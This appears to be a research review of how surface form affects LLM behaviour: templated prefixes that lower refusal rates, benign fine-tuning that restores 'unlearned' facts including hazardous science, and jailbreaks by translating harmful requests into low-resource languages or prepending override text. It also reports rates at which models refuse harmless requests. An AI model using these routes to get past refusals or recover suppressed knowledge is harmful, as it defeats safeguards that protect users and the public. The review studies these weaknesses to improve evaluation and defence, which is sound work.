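The antonym score is the best evidence that form can override meaning. In the subject area's own template, the largest post-trained model gave the original answer to 93% of antonym prompts, the same rate as for synonym prompts. If the model had been following the meaning, reversing the meaning should have changed how often it gave that answer.

Yet the antonym prompts don't always reverse the meaning. In the one for countries, a place is "specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" its partner. Lacking detachment means, if anything, being attached, so "France" is still a reasonable way to end the sentence.

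Even where the meaning does change, the model may just be bad at opposites. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) found that BERT, an early language model, couldn't properly tell true statements from false ones made by adding or removing "not", but learned to after training on labelled examples. The OLMo 2 models saw no such examples in this fine-tuning. Every sentence ended with the partner, so they had no reason to learn when to leave it out.

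Shaib and colleagues also report that switching templates reduced the largest model's performance less on antonym prompts (37 points) than on synonym prompts (51 points). They suggest that the model may depend more on syntax when the meaning is unclear. I would expect the opposite pattern if that were true, since the more a model depends on the template, the more its performance should drop when the template changes.

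The disfluent prompts limit the claim much more clearly. They keep the sequence of parts of speech but destroy the meaning, and accuracy in the subject area's own template falls to 13%. In all six models, nonsense in the right template did no better than nonsense in the wrong one. If the sequence of parts of speech were enough to indicate the area, the right template should have helped at least a little.

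Function words may explain part of the difference between antonyms and nonsense. Of the nine words between the two names in the country sentence, the antonym version keeps four ("is", "to", "a" and "with"), while the disfluent version, "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under", keeps only "to". Priming experiments found that language models are very sensitive to repeated function words, so the OLMo 2 models may have learned a frame of function words rather than an abstract pattern. Testing them on nonsense that keeps the function words would help check this.

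The results on paraphrases also suggest that vocabulary matters. The largest model got 84% right when the paraphrase came from the question's own area, but 50% when it came from another. The template can't have caused this drop, because the paraphrases don't use it. The country paraphrase does repeat the phrase "a fundamental association" from the training sentence, and the model could have learned to link phrases like that to an area too.

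In the fine-tuning experiment, the six models gave the original answer to between 7% and 28% of disfluent prompts in the area's own template, so correct answers to nonsense questions such as "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" were the exception. Zewe, who covered the study for MIT News, wrote instead that models often gave the correct answer even when the question was complete nonsense.

### Memorised pairs

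A simpler explanation for answering "France" to a nonsensical question about Paris is that the two names often occur together, so a model might complete one with the other whatever words come between them.

Shaib and colleagues address this by comparing results across areas. A model that had only memorised the pair should do well on all five prompt types in every template. One that had memorised the exact prompt should do well only on that prompt. A model that had linked particular words to an area should handle exact and synonym prompts in that area but fail on antonyms and nonsense. One that had linked the grammar to the area should also give the original answer to antonym and nonsense prompts.

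The OLMo 2 results don't fit pure memorisation of pairs, because accuracy fell so far with the wrong template and with nonsense. Memorisation could still account for many of the 40% of exact prompts that the largest model completed correctly in another area's template. The results don't fit the profile for grammar either. The antonym results match that profile, but the nonsense results are what we would expect if the model had linked words to the area.

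### Tests on GPT-4o and Llama 4

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same link in models they hadn't fine-tuned. They used tasks from FlanV2, a collection of training data made by inserting examples into a fixed set of templates. The tasks include labeling a tweet as positive, negative or neutral, and judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

On tweets, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's accuracy with synonym prompts fell from 85% in the area's own templates to 48% in other templates. Accuracy fell from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 44% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, scored 33% in both sets of templates.

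"Own" and "other" have a different meaning here, based on the model's performance. The researchers didn't have full knowledge of the training data, so they couldn't tell which templates a model had seen with which task. They counted a template as an example's own if the model answered the example correctly in it, and as other if the model answered wrongly.

This is close to circular. Suppose some instructions confuse a model for reasons unrelated to subject area. The model will fail on them, the test will label them foreign, and the model will probably fail again when synonyms replace some of the words. This would produce a gap between own and foreign templates even if the model had no link between syntax and subject. The gap does show that these models are sensitive to how an instruction is phrased, but it doesn't explain the cause.

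The samples also look small. Llama's scores on tweets are all multiples of a sixth for its own templates and of a ninth for the others, which suggests that some of them are based on only a few prompts. Some scores are also odd. For example, when judging whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4o scored 89% with nonsensical instructions in its own templates but 44% with synonyms. The scoring method, which searched each response for the correct label, may contribute to this.

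Llama 4's scores on the sentence-pair task hardly changed between own and foreign templates. Shaib and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation, but a model could produce the same result by ignoring a garbled instruction and working out the task from the rest of the prompt. The tweet prompts printed in their paper end with the options "positive, negative, neutral", which make the task fairly obvious whatever comes before.

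Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because only OLMo 2 is known to have trained on these tasks. They also didn't test reasoning models. The fine-tuning experiment is much better evidence because the researchers created the link themselves.

### Templates and refusal

If a model links a sentence pattern to a kind of task that never calls for a refusal, the pattern might make the model less likely to refuse. To test this, Shaib and colleagues added text before or after each of 1,000 harmful requests. The text imitated instructions from one of two kinds of training task, in the same five versions as before. Without any added text, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model refused only 40% of the requests.

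The table shows how often it refused with the added text.

| Version of the added text | First task, before request | First task, after request | Maths, before request | Maths, after request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.5% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Synonym | 35.7% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
| Antonym | 19.5% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| Disfluent | 21.5% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 50.5% |
| Paraphrase | 34.9% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 78.5% |

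The sentence pattern can't explain most of the fall in refusals from 40% to 2.5%. The synonym version has the same template and nearly the same meaning, yet the model still refused 35.7% of requests. It refused about as many with the paraphrase, which has a different template. The large drop occurred only with the exact words of the training task, which looks more like the model recognising a familiar instruction than responding to parts of speech.

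The maths results also count against the explanation. Shaib and colleagues write that maths text reduced refusals too, though by less, but in their figures it raised them in eight of the ten conditions. Maths exercises presumably contain few refusals, so if a link with harmless training data made the model less likely to refuse, maths text should have lowered the refusal rate too.

Added text also changes what the user is asking for. When a request follows the instructions for an exercise, the model may try to complete the exercise. Like the past-tense rewordings, this test therefore does not test form alone. A better control would add equally long text that sets no task, or add no text and rewrite the request itself in different templates.

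The experiment counted refusals rather than harmful answers. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that getting past a refusal doesn't always produce a harmful answer, and a model distracted by an exercise might well write something useless.

*When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team, has stronger evidence that harmless training examples can make a model lenient. The team studied requests that combine a format with a topic, such as "Create a list of healthy snacks", where the format is a list and the topic is healthy snacks. They compared 2,134 harmful requests with versions cut down to the topic, and 32 of 36 models gave harmful answers more often to the full requests. A weakness of this comparison is that a bare topic is hardly a request, so a model may not know what to do with it.

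Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment avoids that weakness. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions, which all asked for a list or all asked for a poem, depending on the copy. Each copy then gave harmful answers more often when a harmful request asked for the format it had trained on. Mixing in instructions that specified no format reduced the effect.

It made little difference whether the format came at the start of the instruction ("Create a list to ...") or at the end ("... by creating a list"). The two versions have different sentence patterns but ask for the same thing. The model had apparently come to associate harmless requests with lists, or with the word "list", rather than with the grammar of the instruction.

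## Unlearned facts that return after training on similar sentences

Harmless training examples can undo unlearning too. After a developer trains a model to forget some facts, the model can start giving them again if someone else fine-tunes it on harmless text that doesn't contain them. Researchers call this benign relearning. It can happen by accident, since people fine-tune models for many purposes, and it suggests that the facts were never removed from the model's weights.

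Training on some harmless texts brings back much more of the forgotten material than training on others. Yoon and colleagues argue that the effective texts resemble the forgotten text mostly in form rather than topic.

### Three unlearning methods

Gradient ascent reverses normal training on the forget set. Its updates stay equally strong however bad the model's predictions already are, so a long run can damage everything else the model knows.

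Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. Let r be the probability that the model now gives a forgotten text, divided by the probability it gave originally. Training then minimises

loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting that developers choose. With β = 1, the downward push on the text's log probability is 2r/(1 + r). At the start r is 1 and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. Once the text is a tenth as probable as it was, the push has fallen to about 0.18.

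SCRUB keeps a copy of the original model as a teacher. Training alternates between the retain set, where the model learns to match the teacher's predictions, and the forget set, where it learns to differ from them.

### The topical explanation

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, showed that a little training on related text can bring back an unlearned fact. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. One of these authors wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. After unlearning by gradient ascent, a small model asked to complete the pair of titles wrote "Tensor Law" instead of *Le Petit Sultan*. Training on questions that mentioned only *Promise by the Seine* restored the right title. In another test, training on general facts about Harry Potter characters led a model to reproduce passages of a novel that it had unlearned.

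Their explanation is that unlearning lowers the probability of each token given the tokens before it, but leaves the links between parts of a text in place. If later training makes the first part of a text probable again, those links make the rest probable too.

In one experiment, Llama 2 7B memorised strings of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, then was trained to unlearn the male names until it never produced the pair. After further training on text that stopped at "Anthony", the model produced "Mark" again, although the new text never contained that name. When the memorised strings had repeated the pair seven times, the model produced it in 100% of tests after 17 training steps. With three repetitions it did so in 23% of tests, and with one it never did.

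Hu and colleagues also varied the text used for relearning. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, English women's names did so 20% of the time, and both gibberish and Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so 9% of the time. They conclude that related text works better, but these figures could equally support an explanation based on form. The Japanese text contained the cue word but did no better than gibberish. The women's names contained neither half of the pair, but they looked like the forgotten strings and restored the pair about twice as often.

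### BLUR and the number of training steps

*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that includes relearning texts at three levels of relevance. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the most relevant text described Harry, the next covered wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant was Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text. For a model that had unlearned 200 famous people, the levels were films and celebrities, car brands, and Lorem Ipsum.

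They scored recovery with ROUGE-L, the share of words in the original model's answer that reappear in the same order in the new answer. The table gives these scores for two of the methods.

| Forgotten content | Method | After unlearning | High relevance | Medium relevance | Lorem Ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 29% | 49% | 35% | 29% |
| Harry Potter | NPO | 28% | 49% | 33% | 29% |
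| Hazardous science | Gradient ascent | 12% | 31% | 17% | 15% |
| Hazardous science | NPO | 8% | 26% | 17% | 15% |
| Famous people | Gradient ascent | 18% | 29% | 27% | 16% |
| Famous people | NPO | 11% | 25% | 26% | 10% |

For Harry Potter and hazardous science, training on more relevant text is clearly associated with greater recovery of unlearned facts. For famous people, text about car brands restored about as much as text about films and celebrities, which is hard to explain by topic alone.

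ROUGE-L also gives credit for sentence form. If the original answer was "The wizarding bank is Gringotts", "The wizarding bank is Barclays" scores 80%. A model that has gone back to writing fluent sentences will therefore score higher even if it has recovered no facts.

Yoon and colleagues object that the comparison was unequal. The relearning texts differ in length, and BLUR trains on each one only once, so longer texts produce more updates. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement at the end can miss the peak. When they gave every text the same number of steps and recorded the best score at any step, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For Harry Potter, even Lorem Ipsum did about as well as the other texts.

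The objection about length is fair, but unequal training can't explain the gap between the high- and medium-relevance texts in the hazardous-science test, because both already had the same number of steps. Taking the best of several fluctuating scores is also biased, because it favors scores that fluctuate more and tends to shrink real differences.

Yoon and colleagues also overstate BLUR's conclusion. They say it found that topic is the dominant factor, but BLUR says only that relevance "can affect the success of relearning". Hu and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply.

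### The names of invented authors

TOFU has 20 questions about each of 200 fictional authors. BLUR left it out of its relearning tests because levels of relevance are hard to define for fictional people, but Yoon and colleagues used it for their main experiment. They took a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned all 4,000 answers and made it unlearn ten of the authors.

The target questions ask for a forgotten author's name, for example "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City ...?" The answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. After unlearning, Yoon and colleagues trained the model on one of two harmless sets:

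- Same-author questions ask something else about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
- Same-form questions ask for the names of other authors, such as one born in Taipei, in nearly the same words as the target questions.

They measured similarity of form with edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other:

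similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer string

Changing "Who wrote Emma?" to "Who wrote Dune?" takes four substitutions. Both questions have 15 characters, so their similarity is 1 − 4/15, or about 0.73. The average similarity to the target questions was 0.23 for the same-author questions and 0.45 for the same-form questions.

In one comparison, the share of forgotten names that the model gave again was as follows.

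| Steps of further training | Same-author questions | Same-form questions |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

With only ten forgotten authors, each name accounts for about ten percentage points, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. Training on same-form questions also restored more names after unlearning with NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB suppressed the names soonest, and same-form training restored all of them. A smaller model, Phi-1.5, also recovered forgotten names after same-form training.

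As a control, Yoon and colleagues gave both kinds of further training to a model that had never learned about the ten authors. It never produced any of their names, so the further training can't have taught the names to the unlearned model, and they must have survived unlearning.

Yoon and colleagues also explain the BLUR results by similarity of form, but this is much less convincing because the relearning texts within each BLUR test differ by less than 0.05 in their similarity to the forgotten text. The two sets of author questions differ by 0.22.

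*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) gives reason to doubt that the effect extends far. In its relearning tests, also on TOFU, training on the forgotten examples themselves produced strong recovery, while indirect substitutes produced far less. The retained TOFU data presumably include name questions of the same form, but these make up only about one question in twenty. The effect may therefore require a high concentration of such questions, and people are unlikely to fine-tune a model only on requests for authors' full names by accident.

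### Template words and keywords

Yoon and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why the names survived. An answer such as "The author's full name is Hina Ameen" consists of template words, which recur in answers about other authors, and keywords, here the name. They compared how badly the model predicts each:

loss ratio = average loss on template words ÷ average loss on keywords

The loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. If the model gives each template word a probability of 1% and each part of the name 10%, the losses are about 4.6 and 2.3, and the ratio of template loss to name loss is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean unlearning had made the template and the name equally improbable.

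The ratio climbed steadily during unlearning, so the model was losing the template faster than the names. The target questions have similar wording, as do their answers, so many examples train the model away from the same few phrases. Training on sentences of the same form then restores those phrases, and once the model can begin its answer again, it also produces the name.

If this is right, the model should give the name once someone else supplies the template. Yoon and colleagues tested this by adding the opening of the answer, up to the word "is", after the question. The unlearned model then gave the right name about 90% of the time, even at stages when it rarely did so unaided. This is the best evidence in their study because the test changes only one thing and doesn't depend on any measure of similarity. Qi and colleagues found a similar weakness in refusals, which depend heavily on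 the first few words of the response.

The result also fits the account in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* quite well. In that paper, "Anthony" brought back "Mark" because the link between them had survived, much as the question and the template bring back the name here. The two teams disagree about which harmless text restores the cue, but in both accounts unlearning makes a fact harder to retrieve without removing it.

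Measurements inside the model support this finding. Training on same-form questions moved the weights in a direction much closer to that produced by the target questions than training on same-author questions did. This explains how the names come back, but it doesn't establish that grammar is responsible, because questions that call for the same kind of answer might move the weights similarly whatever their grammar.

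### Harry Potter and the replaced words

TOFU is artificial because the model learned its facts from a small set of uniform questions shortly before unlearning them. Yoon and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Llama 2 7B and Harry Potter, which the model knew from pretraining. The targets were ten trivia questions beginning "What is", such as one about Harry's birthday.

The topical set contained BLUR's paragraphs about Harry Potter, which include full or partial answers to five of the ten questions. The same-form set contained trivia about other stories, such as Frodo's birthday and the significance of Sherlock Holmes's magnifying glass. Training on the Harry Potter paragraphs hardly helped the model recover the answers, even though some were in the text. Training on the trivia restored good answers, and scores were sometimes higher than before unlearning.

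Those high scores are suspect, because training on Frodo's birthday can't teach a model more about Harry Potter than it originally knew. This was a base model, without the post-training that makes models good at answering questions, so the ten question-and-answer pairs may have taught it how to answer. The Harry Potter paragraphs gave it no such practice, and rewriting them as questions with a different construction would have made a better comparison.

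Another experiment partly deals with this problem by using unlearned text that isn't in question form. The model had unlearned a collection of scientific articles, including a review of ACE, an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure. Yoon and colleagues took sentences from the review and replaced the words that answered their test questions with unrelated words. In the altered text, ACE cuts "the meadow lattice into the potent thunder sextile". They compared this text with questions and answers built like the test questions but about things like musical notes and constellations.

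Training on the garbled sentences restored almost everything after about 24 steps. Training on the questions restored much less, although they matched the format of the test. Similarity to the forgotten text therefore mattered more here than similarity to the test questions.

Shared words, rather than sentence structure, could explain this result. The garbled sentences still contain "ACE", "motif", "catalytic" and "ion" in their original places, surrounded by the original function words, while the musical questions don't mention ACE. A surviving link between "ACE" and the words that used to follow it would produce the same result, just as "Anthony" led to "Mark". To isolate structure, researchers would have to replace those topic words too and see whether the facts still came back.

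### Models that only learned to refuse

Instead of unlearning in the strict sense, some developers train the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. Yoon and colleagues compared two such methods with gradient ascent and NPO on the invented authors. The models trained to refuse stopped giving the names sooner than the others, but after a few steps of same-form training they gave nearly all of them again. The models trained with gradient ascent and NPO recovered fewer names.

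The return of unlearned facts makes sense if refusal training leaves the original answer intact and only teaches the model to give a different reply. Training on normally answered questions about other authors would then teach the model to answer this kind of question with a name again.

The advantage of gradient ascent and NPO may not hold against stronger relearning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trained unlearned models on the forgotten TOFU examples themselves, and the models quickly recovered the facts whether they had been unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training.

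### Is it syntax?

Yoon and colleagues call the hidden cause of relearning "syntax", but edit distance is a poor measure of syntax because it counts character changes. "Cats sleep" and "Dogs bark" have the same structure but a similarity of only 0.2. "Cats sleep" and "Cats sheep" score 0.9, though "Cats sheep" isn't a sentence.

An appendix therefore adds two measures of grammatical similarity. One compares the sequences of parts of speech in two sentences. The other counts the branches shared by their parse trees, which are diagrams of how words group into phrases.

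| Similarity to the target questions | Same-author questions | Same-form questions |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Parse trees | 0.15 | 0.50 |

These figures show that the same-form questions are closer in grammar. But those questions are also closer in several other ways, so something other than grammar may have restored the names.

The appendix also reports a test that used each of the three measures to select the 190 questions most similar to the targets. Training on any of the three selections restored between 60 and 80% of the names, and Yoon and colleagues conclude that the effect doesn't depend on the measure. But 190 is also the number of authors the model was meant to remember. If each author has one question asking for a full name, using any of the three measures probably selected much the same questions. A useful test would need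 questions that the measures rank differently.

Besides grammar, the same-form questions share at least three things with the target questions: they use the same words, such as "full name" and "born", they ask for the same kind of fact, and they go from a description to a name. The same-author questions go from a name to some other fact, which probably explains why they failed to bring back the forgotten names even though they contain them. Training a model to give Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace doesn't train it to get from the birthplace to the name.

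Training on two further sets of questions would separate these possibilities. One set would ask for other authors' names in a different construction, as in "Someone born in Taipei became a novelist. Who was it?" The other would keep the construction but ask for a different kind of fact, as in "What is the full height of the tower built in Paris in 1889?" If the tower questions brought back the names, the effect could be called syntactic. Without that test, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that facts return when training restores the familiar wording of the question and its answer. Structural priming hints that models could respond to structure alone, but priming is much stronger when sentences share words.

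### Paraphrasing the forget set

If uniform wording lets the model drop the template and keep the name, the remedy is to vary the wording before unlearning. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the target questions in different ways, and discarded versions that changed the meaning or were too similar to each other. Average similarity to the same-form questions fell from 0.45 to 0.22. They left the answers unchanged.

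After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrased questions, same-form training no longer brought back any names. The loss ratio settled near 1, so the names were losing probability along with the template. When given the opening of the answer, the model produced the name 30% of the time after 25 steps of unlearning and never at the later stages tested. Paraphrases from Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, worked nearly as well as those from GPT-4o.

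The model also forgot in fewer steps, which damaged it less. The table shows how well it kept other knowledge, averaged over three measures where higher is better.

| Knowledge to keep | Original questions | Paraphrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| Real authors | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| World facts | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| The other invented authors | 0.16 | 0.31 |

With paraphrasing, the model remembered more about the other 190 invented authors, but it still did poorly. The probability it gave to the correct answer, one of the three measures, rose from 0.004 to 0.06. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025), a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on similar data scored 0.99 before any unlearning. So even with paraphrasing, the model had lost much of what it was supposed to remember, and some of its resistance to relearning may come from this general damage.

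Wu and colleagues found that varied wording also helps earlier, when the model first learns a fact. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, giving each fact either one description or three, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" and "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry". Llama 2 7B then gave the right ending of an unseen sentence an average probability of 0.47 after one description and 0.68 after three. Unlearning also worked better on the better-learned facts, both for the original sentences and for new paraphrases, relative to the damage it did to other facts.

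This is probably because a model that has seen only one description of a fact partly learns the sentence instead of the fact, so removing the fact in one wording has little effect on the others. Developers can rarely control how many ways the internet describes a fact. Wu and colleagues also found that a fact is harder to remove when the same passage contains others worth keeping, and facts usually appear in such passages.

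Paraphrasing has also helped in a different kind of unlearning. *Recover-to-Forget* (2025) uses paraphrases of the forgotten text to estimate how the full model's weights should change, and reports that doing so improves both forgetting and retention of other knowledge.

### Asking unlearned models in other words

Relearning requires access to training, but a simpler check changes only the questions put to the unlearned model. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) collects an early set of such checks for a model whose developers had tried to make it forget Harry Potter. The eight include prompts in other languages, prompts that try to get around safeguards, and ordinary tasks that draw on the forgotten knowledge. The model seemed to have forgotten the books when tested with its developers' own measure of familiarity, but Lynch and colleagues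 found that it answered questions about Harry Potter as well as the original model did.

None of the eight methods is simply an English paraphrase. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) comes closer, with 13,131 test prompts about 200 famous people: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 direct questions and 6,984 prompts designed to extract the answer by other means.

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, built on RWKU to compare formats directly. A model might have to say when Stephen King was born, fill the year into a sentence, or choose it from a list. The table shows how far four methods reduced the probability of the right answer in Llama 3 8B, relative to before unlearning. The last two methods train the model to refuse questions about the forgotten people, and the last one also lowers the probability of the old answers.

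| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Answer spelled out by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| "I don't know" training | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| Preference training towards refusal | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |

The methods that teach refusal worked best on direct questions, the format they train on, and hardly at all on multiple choice. Gradient ascent and NPO, which train on plain text, worked about equally well on direct questions and fill-in-the-blank prompts, but their effect shrank when the answer was a letter such as "B" or a string of separate characters. Both methods had lowered the probability that the model would write "1947", but it could still use the year to pick an option.

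The multiple-choice figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because a model without the relevant knowledge still sometimes picks the right option by luck. If there were four options, the probability of a correct answer could fall only from 71% to 25%, a relative reduction of 65%. Gradient ascent achieved a 20% reduction, about a third of the maximum, and "I don't know" training achieved about a tenth of the maximum.

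"I don't know" training cut the probability of correct answers to direct questions by 58% for people the model was supposed to forget and by 48% for people it was supposed to remember. On multiple-choice questions about the remembered people, the reduction was only 5%. The model had largely learned to answer direct questions less often, whoever they were about. Here the trained behaviour does seem to have attached to form, although the form is a type of task and not a grammatical construction.

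Instead of targeting any wording, Ye and colleagues propose redirecting the model's representation of a person to someone else's, so that a question about Stephen King draws on what the model knows about Donald Trump. This method did better than the others in every format on Llama 3, and harmed other knowledge less in nearly all of them. The reductions ranged from 71% for direct questions to 25% for multiple choice, so unlearning still depended on format.

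Later evaluations routinely include altered questions. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reported that simple changes to the prompt raised accuracy on supposedly forgotten material by up to 1,750%. An increase that large, 18.5-fold, is possible only if accuracy started at about 5% or lower. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested models unlearned with four fine-tuning methods on adversarial and multilingual questions, and concluded that good results on plain questions don't ensure that the facts stay hidden.

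Researchers also have to decide how to combine the results from several paraphrases. An earlier protocol averaged them. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) counts a fact as forgotten only if none of the paraphrases recovers it. If one wording in ten recovers the fact, averaging gives a forgetting score of 90%, even though anyone who tries all ten wordings will get the answer. As with ASR@10, the stricter score can be used to compare two unlearning methods only if both are tested with the same number of paraphrases.

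## Refusal and unlearning in other languages

Translation changes the form of a request far more than any English rewording. The Japanese version of "Explain how to graft an apple tree" uses different words and a different script, and puts the verb last. The meaning should stay the same, as should the grammatical mood (a command) and the implied purpose (getting instructions). If refusal training had attached to the surface form of its English examples, translation should disrupt refusals more than almost any other rewording.

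Translation also tests how well a model knows the language. Japanese is grammatically very unlike English and is high-resource, meaning models have plenty of Japanese text to train on, so translating into Japanese mostly tests form. A failure in a low-resource language, which has little training text, could equally come from poor comprehension or from safety training that left the language out.

### The 2023 studies

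In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful English instructions into 12 languages with Google Translate. They gave these to GPT-4, translated the answers back into English and labelled each one as harmful, a refusal or unclear. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 1% of the instructions in English, but to 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani.

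People usually cite a higher figure, 79%, which counts an instruction as a success if it got a harmful answer in any of the four low-resource languages, while each instruction had only one try in English. By the same measure, the success rate was 22% for the four medium-resource languages and 11% for the four high-resource ones.

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first tested ChatGPT on 15 prompts in 30 languages. Its average rate of unsafe answers was about 11% in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones. They then had native speakers translate 315 prompts into nine languages.

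The table shows the larger tests, with one attempt per language. The figures for Yong and colleagues are averages over the languages in each group.

| Languages | GPT-4 (Yong): harmful | GPT-4 (Yong): unclear | ChatGPT (Deng): unsafe | ChatGPT (Deng): invalid | GPT-4 (Deng): unsafe | GPT-4 (Deng): invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| High-resource | 3% | 1% | 4% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
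| Medium-resource | 8% | 3% | 11% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Low-resource | 35% | 43% | 15% | 7% | 10% | 6% |

The two papers' groups don't match exactly. Deng and colleagues count Bengali as low-resource because it falls below their cutoff of 0.1% of a large collection of web text, while Yong and colleagues count it as medium-resource. Bengali also accounts for much of ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe answers in low-resource languages. The model gave unsafe answers to 28% of the prompts in Bengali, 8% in Swahili, which is also low-resource, and 18% in Thai, which is medium-resource. The amount of text in a language therefore seems to be only a rough guide to how often the model answers unsafely.

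Bad translation doesn't explain the failures. When Deng and colleagues replaced the human translations with machine translations, ChatGPT's average failure rate over the nine languages rose only from 10.2% to 11.2%.

### Unusable answers

About two-thirds of GPT-4's answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear. The model often identified the language or translated the request into English instead of answering it. Sometimes it repeated phrases, or misread a request for a computer script as one for a play. These failures to understand or write the language make the attack success rate hard to interpret, because a model that can't produce a usable answer looks safer than it is.

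The clearest case is Hmong, where GPT-4 refused only 5% of the instructions. The attack success rate was still only 29%, mainly because the model rarely wrote anything usable. Of the answers that were either harmful or refusals, 86% were harmful in Hmong, compared with 76% in Zulu, 49% in Scots Gaelic and 47% in Guarani.

The same problem affects Llama 2 Chat, which Deng and colleagues also tested. It gave unsafe answers to only 1.7% of prompts in low-resource languages, slightly less than in high-resource ones, but 33% of its answers were invalid.

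Poor comprehension can even protect a model. Deng and colleagues put a well-known English text meant to override refusals before each prompt, and 81% of ChatGPT's answers across the nine languages were unsafe. When they translated that text too, the rate fell to 59%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They suggest that the model didn't fully understand the translated text.

Poor comprehension can't fully explain the harmful answers, because a model that understood nothing of a Zulu request couldn't answer it harmfully. GPT-4 must have understood many requests well enough to answer them but, for some reason, not well enough to refuse. Yong and colleagues say that they showed how translation gets past the safeguards but not why.

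### Models of 2025 and 2026

Some open models from 2024 still refused harmful prompts far less often in Somali than in English. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four of them on 100 harmful prompts in both languages. Refusals fell from 100% in English to 7% in Somali for Llama 3.1 8B, from 96% to 25% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 100% to 60% for Gemma 2 9B. Aya 23 8B, which was built to be multilingual, fell from 83% to 5%. These figures don't show how many of the other responses were harmful.

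Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, measured unsafe answers directly in up to 60 languages. They replaced the harmful words in 200 English requests with labelled gaps, translated the sentences, and filled the gaps with harmful words in the target language. They also filled the gaps with harmless words to create matching harmless requests.

| Model | Unsafe answers, original English | Unsafe answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
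|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Translation made Olmo much less safe, hardly affected Qwen, and made Llama and Gemma safer. On a second set of 500 requests, Gemma instead gave more unsafe answers after translation (3.2%, against 0.8% in English), while Llama still did slightly worse in English. A model's results in English are therefore a poor predictor of its results in other languages.

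The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the translated versions also include paraphrases and new words in the gaps. The last column probably overstates mistaken refusals, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Still, Qwen's low rates on both kinds of request show that a model can refuse harmful requests in dozens of languages without refusing nearly everything.

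Local details also affected which requests got unsafe answers. Neuwinger and colleagues made versions that named local groups, institutions and events instead of generic ones. With the wording otherwise unchanged, the local and generic versions got unsafe answers about equally often. But of the underlying requests that got an unsafe answer in either version, fewer than half got one in both. A translated English test keeps its English-centred subject matter, so it can miss failures that have little to do with grammar.

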